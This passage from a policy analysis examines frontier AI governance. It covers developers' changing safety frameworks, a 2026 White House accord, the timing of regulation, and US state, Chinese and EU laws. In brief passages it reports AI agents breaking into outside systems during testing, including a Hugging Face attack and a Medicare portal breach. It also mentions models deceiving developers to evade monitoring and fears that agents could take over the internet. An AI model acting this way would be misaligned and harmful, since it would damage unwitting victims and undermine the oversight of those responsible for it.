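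Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, instead rated six arrangements for governing AI against six requirements drawn from political theory. Developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four requirements, including accountability. The ratings are one person's judgements, and he included the commitments knowing that they had the weakest design of the six. His most useful observation about resilience is that no other institution is in place to take over if a developer's internal safety governance breaks down.

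### How the frameworks changed

Developers change their frameworks often. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, the ninth version. The table below draws on Anthropic's change log (2026), Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and accounts of the other two companies' frameworks from OpenAI, Fortune (2025), Stelling and colleagues, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The verdicts on the direction of change are judgements, and the companies would dispute some of them.

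| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; wider scope to lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weakened |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Strengthened and clarified |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two capability levels; persuasion removed; may release a "critical risk" model if a rival has | Levels clarified, limits weakened |
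| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weakened |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Vaguer thresholds and monitoring; risk compared with competitors' models | Mostly weakened |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Pause commitment dropped; regular risk reports added | Action weakened, disclosure strengthened |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Clarified |
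| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Earlier tracking of some risks; higher security standard for misuse | Strengthened |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | An oversight trust can request outside review of risk reports | Strengthened |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Clarified, by Anthropic's account |

Developers have weakened their frameworks in some ways and strengthened them in others. The weakening changes tended to affect the promises that would be most expensive to keep, such as pausing or defending against the most capable attackers, while the strengthening changes mostly concerned tracking, reporting and review.

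**Anthropic.** The February 2026 rewrite matters most because Anthropic justified it with essentially the same argument as the two-company example. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, it would fall behind and less careful developers would take the lead. It therefore moved some of its former commitments, including protecting its models from theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, but kept its existing safeguards.

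Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, since an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. In return, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some used only inside the company. Outsiders such as the evaluation group METR have begun to scrutinise these reports, but Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the underlying problem is competition, as the company claims, it should push harder for regulation,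 and Williams and Freund think its efforts have lagged.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had a few other lapses that it considered minor. It published these findings voluntarily. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but a company bound by someone else's rule could not have changed the interval on its own.

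Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than "medium" risk. Its revised rules allow it to release a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival already had, Fortune reported. The old and new limits aren't perfectly comparable, because the new risk levels describe what a model can do and come with required safeguards. But the clause about rivals clearly weakens the rules, as does dropping the promise of a team to look for new kinds of risk. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

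The framework still affects what OpenAI tells the public. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels in the September 2025 revision, but Stelling and colleagues found the new definitions less precise. They are right about one of their examples, a threshold that had referred to doubling the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024 and now refers only to "historical rates". The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who makes the decision. The April 2026 update made some improvements of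 a different kind, but it didn't restore the lost detail.

All three companies now have some provision that ties their safeguards to what competitors do. Each provision is reasonable on its own, since a company gains little by holding back a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. Together, though, they mean that when one company weakens its safeguards, the others' commitments weaken too. None of the three has offered to slow or pause development before its rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

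### Voluntary testing and the incidents of 2026

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added to these arrangements a voluntary federal scheme for testing models before release. Officials settled the details with the companies over the summer. Alex Goryachev, writing on his own website, describes testing up to 30 days before public release, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published the framework and that smaller developers are unhappy about this.

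Keeping a document secret may be justified if it describes how to test for dangerous capabilities, but the public then can't tell whether a company has kept to a voluntary scheme. A company can also leave such a scheme whenever it likes, or make an exception, as Anthropic did in Britain with Mythos 5.1.

The developers' own controls failed over the summer. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing, and that some of the targeted organisations never noticed.

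Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company's procedures also had a known gap. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that, by OpenAI's own account, outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Safeguards that begin at public launch cannot prevent damage a model causes earlier.

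The companies' record on disclosure is mixed. OpenAI made the Hugging Face attack public in July and by early August had explained how its agents coordinated during it. Disclosure went worse in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

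Some of this counts in favour of self-governance. The companies published embarrassing facts about themselves, and outsiders would know much less if they hadn't. But the companies also largely controlled the timing. Victims that never noticed the intrusion depended almost entirely on the developer being willing to disclose it. Outsiders also can't tell from the published cases how many others the companies missed or kept to themselves.

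The European Central Bank did not wait for the developers to act, and gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. This requirement applies to the potential victims, which regulators already supervise, but not to the companies whose models would be used in the attacks.

### The September accord

The White House responded to the incidents with the accord of 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

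The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the possibility that a model hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
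4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and the National Law Review observes that it is familiar from banking and other regulated industries. Following it would fill some of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks. It also addresses the summer's incidents by covering models in training.

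But the accord carries no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It has no rules on who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or how much access the auditor gets. The company chooses and pays the auditor and doesn't have to publish the results. In the incentive example, the accord could raise the chance that a company's own board detects a problem. It does much less to raise the chance that anyone outside the company detects one, and the penalty remains zero unless another law imposes one.

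The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord between the president and six companies. It argues that because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish those that break them. The commission polices deceptive business practices, and a false public promise can be one. On this view, the accord combines the speed and flexibility of self-governance with a real threat of enforcement. The president and the companies could agree on it without waiting for Congress, and they can revise it as the technology changes. Companies can also pick a competent auditor before the government sets up a licensing scheme.

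Speed and flexibility are advantages because the models improve so quickly, but the enforcement argument is weaker. The commission would need to show that a company had broken a promise, and the accord asks for "robust" controls without defining them. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide what is robust, and worries that such vague terms give the executive wide latitude to punish companies it dislikes. This kind of enforcement also falls hardest on the companies that promise most, since a developer that signed nothing would have no promise to break. A developer worried about being sued could also make its framework vaguer.

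The other main objection is that pledges like these delay legislation by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. The 2023 commitments are some evidence for this. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Three years later there was still no such federal law, and the White House responded to a much more serious situation with another voluntary document. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated it as if it had solved the problem, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

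The voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to build on, and California and New York both passed laws while the 2023 commitments were still in force, so pledges evidently don't prevent legislation. It is harder to know whether they slowed it in Congress, which might have passed nothing anyway.

The accord mentions later turning its steps into law but sets no date or criteria for doing so.

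## The costs of regulating too early and too late

Whoever decides when to turn the September accord's steps into law faces a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

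Writers on technology policy now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve it. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily.

### How early rules go wrong

Legislators can rarely write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes along with that purpose. A speed limit of 55 is a proxy for safe driving. It punishes some safe drivers and permits some dangerous ones, but it is still worth having because drivers can follow it and police can check it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls a rule misspecified when its proxy stops serving the rule's purpose.

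The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of regulating too early. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance and wrote an elaborate royalty scheme for them. The act's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. MP3 players later copied music from hard drives, so a federal appeals court ruled that an early player, the Rio, fell outside the act, and acknowledged that this decision would effectively gut it.

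Opponents can also exploit a loose proxy. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, which did not count as being in orbit. The two countries did not agree on better wording until 1979.

The article's cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. One of them counts against waiting, because it suggests that legislators can write bad rules even for technologies they have had decades to study. The main wording of the US law against computer hacking dates from 1996, yet read literally, it made breaking a website's terms of service a crime. Prosecutors brought several such cases before the courts narrowed the law.

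For frontier AI, the most important proxy is the amount of computation used in training, and it can stop tracking risk in at least two ways. Training methods improve, so developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, a dangerous model that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, far below California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's lower one a few months later. A small company could then build it outside both laws. Developers can also improve a model's performance after training, for instance by having it use more computation while working on a problem, which a training threshold doesn't count. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by Chinese institutes, notes that this computation has made models much better at hard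 tasks.

Frequent review is one remedy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants the government to reconsider the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace computing thresholds with capability thresholds. The World Internet Conference already defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed number. Such a definition goes out of date more slowly, but it is harder to apply because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. A developer with weak tests could conclude in good faith that its model is not covered.

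### How delay goes wrong

People can learn from a harm only if they can recover from it. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would be costly, but it would show regulators where the weaknesses were, and they could respond. Waiting for an engineered pandemic to reveal weaknesses would be far worse, because much of the harm could not be undone. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction. It recommends prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and monitoring and adjustment for slow ones. For harms that might be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

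Delay also gives the companies time to become richer and harder to regulate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Mother Jones reported that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). Anthropic lobbies for some rules as well as against others, so the spending alone doesn't show obstruction. But a company with public shareholders and millions of dependent customers has more to lose from a strict rule, and more money to fight it, than it did as a start-up.

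### A small calculation

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows the tradeoff between regulating too early and too late. Mistakes in a rule adopted now would do 10 units of harm, for example by creating pointless paperwork and holding back useful products. Two years of learning would reduce this to 4 units. The harm that the rule is meant to prevent would be 100 units.

Waiting therefore saves 6 in errors but leaves the public unprotected for two years. If the rule would cut the yearly chance of the harm by 2 percentage points, those two years cost 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4, and waiting wins. If it would cut the chance by 5 points, they cost 10, and acting now wins. The two options are equal at 3 points. In general, acting now is better when:

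years of delay × cut in yearly chance × size of harm > error cost now − error cost later

Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about timing because one thinks the rule is worth 2 points and the other thinks 5. Nobody has good enough data to settle a difference that small for a harm that has never happened.

The calculation so far assumes that legislators never revise the rule. Suppose instead that the error cost of 10 is spread over ten years, at 1 a year, and that legislators replace the rule with the better version after two. The errors then cost 2 in the first two years and 4 afterwards, for a total of 6, which is only 2 more than waiting would have cost. A general duty might do less damage where it is wrong but also protect people less. The last row below assumes that its errors cost 0.5 a year and that it reduces the risk by half as much.

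| Rule adopted now | Extra error cost compared with waiting | Harm avoided in two years, 2-point case | Harm avoided in two years, 5-point case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise, never revised | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Precise, replaced after two years | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| General, replaced after two years | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Waiting is better only in the 2-point case, and only if the rule is precise and never revised. On these numbers, a precise rule that legislators later replace does best, though a general duty would do better if it protected people almost as well.

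The argument for an early precise rule depends heavily on whether legislators can be relied on to revise it. If *p* is the chance that they do so on time, the rule's expected extra error cost is 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*). In the 2-point case, this is lower than the 4 for waiting only if *p* is more than one half. New York's quick amendment of its RAISE Act is encouraging, but it mostly brought the act into line with California's law and is little indication of whether legislators will respond to new evidence.

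The calculation leaves out several factors that could change the answer. For example, it assumes that officials will learn as time passes, but they learn little from two years in which companies report nothing. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This lack of reporting strengthens the case for passing a reporting law first, even if detailed rules should wait.

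The argument for waiting assumes that the risk stays constant. If models keep improving quickly, the danger will grow each year. Congress may take two years to pass a law, so starting today would protect people in the third and fourth years, when the danger could be much greater. A later rule also might not be better, because the industry could have more influence over it by then.

Adding up average losses treats a catastrophe as equivalent to a large enough amount of paperwork, but many people would pay much more than the average loss to avoid something irreversible. A bad rule could also do irreversible harm. If it delayed a cure for a major disease, people would die.

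### Anthropic's change of order

Anthropic first supported transparency laws and later called for stricter ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), citing the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might act dangerously on its own or help people make biological weapons, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. Legislation written then, he argued, might have created a lot of low-value compliance work and missed the most important dangers.

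Amodei drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. When the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list at all. The 95% sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement, but this is a believable account of badly specified rules from inside a company that had every opportunity to write good ones. Anthropic could rewrite its framework, but Amodei thought a legislature would find it much harder to revise a law. This was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

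Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting that legislators would later learn from the disclosures what to target. Semafor reported that an essay by Amodei in January 2026 still listed transparency rules among its main remedies.

By June Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now wanted frontier AI regulated somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could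 block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

Amodei thought that the danger had grown and that the expected harm from mistakes in a precise rule had fallen. The evidence for this is good for cyberattacks but much weaker for the other risks. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. For those risks he was proposing to legislate ahead of the evidence, which he had advised against two years earlier. Doing so may well be right, since a biological attack could be far worse and harder to undo than a cyberattack, but the same argument could have been made in 2023.

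The case also does little to support the idea that transparency laws produce the knowledge needed for later rules. The Mythos evidence came from a company's work with its own model, and Amodei didn't attribute it to those laws. He worried that policymakers' early steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a kind of misbehaviour that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

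Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangerous ones. Current models are much more informative, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Legislators facing this dilemma usually have to choose the right moment in a technology's development to act. Amodei instead wants to slow the development so that there is more time to learn before the dangerous stage.

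Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI development starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally among governments, including authoritarian ones. The second step might require the US government to waive antitrust law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

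A follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, which is about what one would expect from a developer worried about losing ground to its rivals.

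### What the critics say

Some critics distrust the person making the argument. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its lead.

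A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that *Politico* published in October, was more damaging. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft also omitted automated AI research from the risks that could justify an order, although it had been one of the four risks listed in June.

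The word "imminent" matters most for timing. If a model were likely to become dangerous over the next year as people built better tools around it, the government might have no power to act until it was nearly too late. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that passing a weak law now could prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. If he is right, a weak early law can be worse than none, a possibility that the calculation above does not include.

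Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't yet ready to be put into legal language. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and was unpersuaded. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival House bill. By the end of November he was saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The draft is hard to reconcile with the June essay, which is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's lobbying but doesn't make the essay's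 argument about timing wrong.

Other critics think even the November proposals come too late. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposals would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time would only give official approval to risky development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, with a pause on advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. If Westover and Sheffield are right about testing, two more years of learning may not do much to reduce the harm from regulatory mistakes, which would remove most of the usual reason for waiting.

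### China's narrow rules

China's regulators have mostly responded to the dilemma by issuing narrow binding rules quickly and adding more as the technology changes. Their rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, followed in January 2023, then rules on generative AI services in August 2023 and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can issue such rules with other ministries without waiting for new legislation.

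The regulator drafted and revised the generative AI measures quickly. It published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which was probably impossible. By July the regulator had softened this to a duty to take effective measures to improve the data, exempted research that companies don't offer to the public, and called the measures "interim".

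This is close to what Collingridge recommended. In the calculation, it makes revision likely and easy, so acting early becomes much more attractive. But companies can't rely on the rules staying the same, and a regulator that can rewrite them so easily has few outside checks on its power.

China's binding measures adopted by the end of 2025 cover frontier risks only partly, since they deal mainly with content, labelling and the registration of services open to the public. The generative AI measures exempt research, so they would not cover a model that broke into outside systems during a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did in 2026, although ordinary laws against hacking still might. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

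The call for testing before deployment in the World Internet Conference's report would go further. The report's contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so the idea has at least some audience in Chinese industry. But the report does not represent the government's position, and according to it, the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Narrow rules work best when regulators can see a problem, respond to it and try again, but regulators may not get a second attempt at the worst frontier risks.

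## How law can require developers to follow their own safety plans

Legislators who worry about writing bad rules can require each company to write its own rules and penalise it for breaking them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). California, New York and Illinois have passed versions of it for frontier AI, but none of the three requires a regulator to approve the company's rules, which was an important step in the original design.

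### Two theories of company-written rules

In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, a company first drafts rules that fit its own operations. The regulator approves the draft or sends it back as too weak. The company's compliance staff then do most of the inspecting and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. The regulator checks that these staff do their job and can prosecute the company for breaking a rule it wrote.

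A company knows its own business, so the rules it writes for itself should fit better than a legislature's, and it can update them faster. The drawbacks are that the regulator has to read every company's rulebook and that companies will try to write rules that require only what they would have done anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this approach suited large companies better than small ones. The reading, at least, would be manageable for frontier AI, because Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at the frontier at only five to ten.

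The same book describes how a regulator can escalate sanctions, starting with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator issues a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures once the company complies. Most cases should end early and at little expense because both sides know the company could eventually lose its licence. For this to work, the regulator must be able to detect breaches and impose sanctions of varying severity. If its only sanction is to shut a company down, it will hardly ever use it, and the company knows that. Small fines alone would give the company little reason to listen to persuasion.

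Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same logic to the choice of regulation itself. A government can start by letting an industry regulate itself, move to enforced self-regulation if that fails, and then write detailed rules of its own. Because the industry's bad conduct triggers each move to stricter regulation, this voluntary-first sequence has a problem for frontier AI: the government responds only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

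Management-based regulation, a similar approach, requires companies to study their own hazards, choose controls and check that the controls work. American seafood processors, for example, have to identify the points where food could become contaminated and monitor each one. In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared this approach with two more familiar ones, in which a government requires either a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a maximum level of smoke.

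Coglianese and Lazer expected that requiring companies to follow their own plans would work best when the government can't easily measure the result and when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, since nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It's less clear that it meets the second, because the leading developers build fairly similar models. But their methods change so fast that any technology the law prescribed would soon be obsolete.

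Whether it is enough to require a plan also depends on whether the company's interests match the public's. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. That can work when using fewer chemicals also saves money. A developer that delays a release usually loses money, so a law that required only a plan would probably achieve little. The three state laws on safety frameworks require developers to comply with their plans as well as write them.

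### The four state laws

The table below is based on the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the RAISE Act as amended, published by the New York State Senate; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). "Large" developers are again those with annual revenue above $500 million.

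| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | October 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | All developers above 10^26 operations |
| What they must write | Safety framework on ten topics | Framework on the same topics, "in detail" | Framework on the same topics | Notice to staff of their rights |
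| What they must publish | Framework, changes to it, and a risk summary with each release | Same as California | Same as California, plus the audit report | Nothing |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Who checks | Attorney General | New state office; Attorney General | Independent auditor; emergency agency; Attorney General | Attorney General |
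| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1,000 per violation |
| What the developer decides | Tests, thresholds and safeguards | Tests, thresholds and safeguards | Tests, thresholds and safeguards | All its safety practices, except how it treats staff who raise concerns |

The ten topics include how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard for the approach. A developer that hardly ever used outside assessors could apparently comply by describing that limited use. New York's wording makes it harder to comply with an empty description, but it also sets no minimum.

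With each release, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but generally has to explain the redactions. All three laws also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The reporting deadlines drop to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 attack on Hugging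 Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal may well have fallen outside the definition.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. However, in all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties, so it isn't clear what would happen to a small developer that ignored them.

California gave no agency the job of inspecting developers. Its Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules to implement the act, which expressly lets it consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. The office can therefore build expertise, but it has no express power to reject a weak framework.

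For the annual audit in Illinois, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can forbid note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

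The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law entitles state officials only to a redacted copy, which seems odd because the audit is supposed to help them enforce the law.

Annual audits should raise the chance of catching a breach. But even a 50% chance of a $3 million penalty would deter only breaches worth less than $1.5 million to the developer, which is very little for a company of this size. The audits will probably have to deter breaches mainly through publicity and directors' desire to avoid embarrassment.

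Legislators in California and New York considered stronger versions of their laws. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act has no audit requirement, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped audits and lowered its fines. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than the one in California's draft.

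Law firms disagree about the combined effect of the state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. "National standard" is closer for the frameworks, because a developer can write one document that covers three nearly identical lists of requirements. "Patchwork" is a better description of the reporting deadlines and audits.

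Connecticut's law bars retaliation against employees who manage severe risks, but it doesn't require developers to have safety frameworks. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 2027. The $1,000 penalty is trivial for these companies, but the Attorney General can also ask a court to order them to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, these provisions are a small part of a package that also covers AI companions and layoff notices, passed after a more ambitious bill collapsed under a veto threat in 2025.

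Protecting employees also matters for the frameworks, because an employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company skipped a test. California and Illinois have similar protections, but New York's final act does not.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties that apply whatever a developer's framework contains. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model above its computation threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by August 2025.

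The act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from developers, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while those that refuse must show the European Commission by other means that they comply. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the act binds both companies.

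The safety chapter requires a framework, as the American laws do, but gives the developer less freedom over its content. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. They also send the EU's AI Office the framework and a report on each model, so officials see more than the public does.

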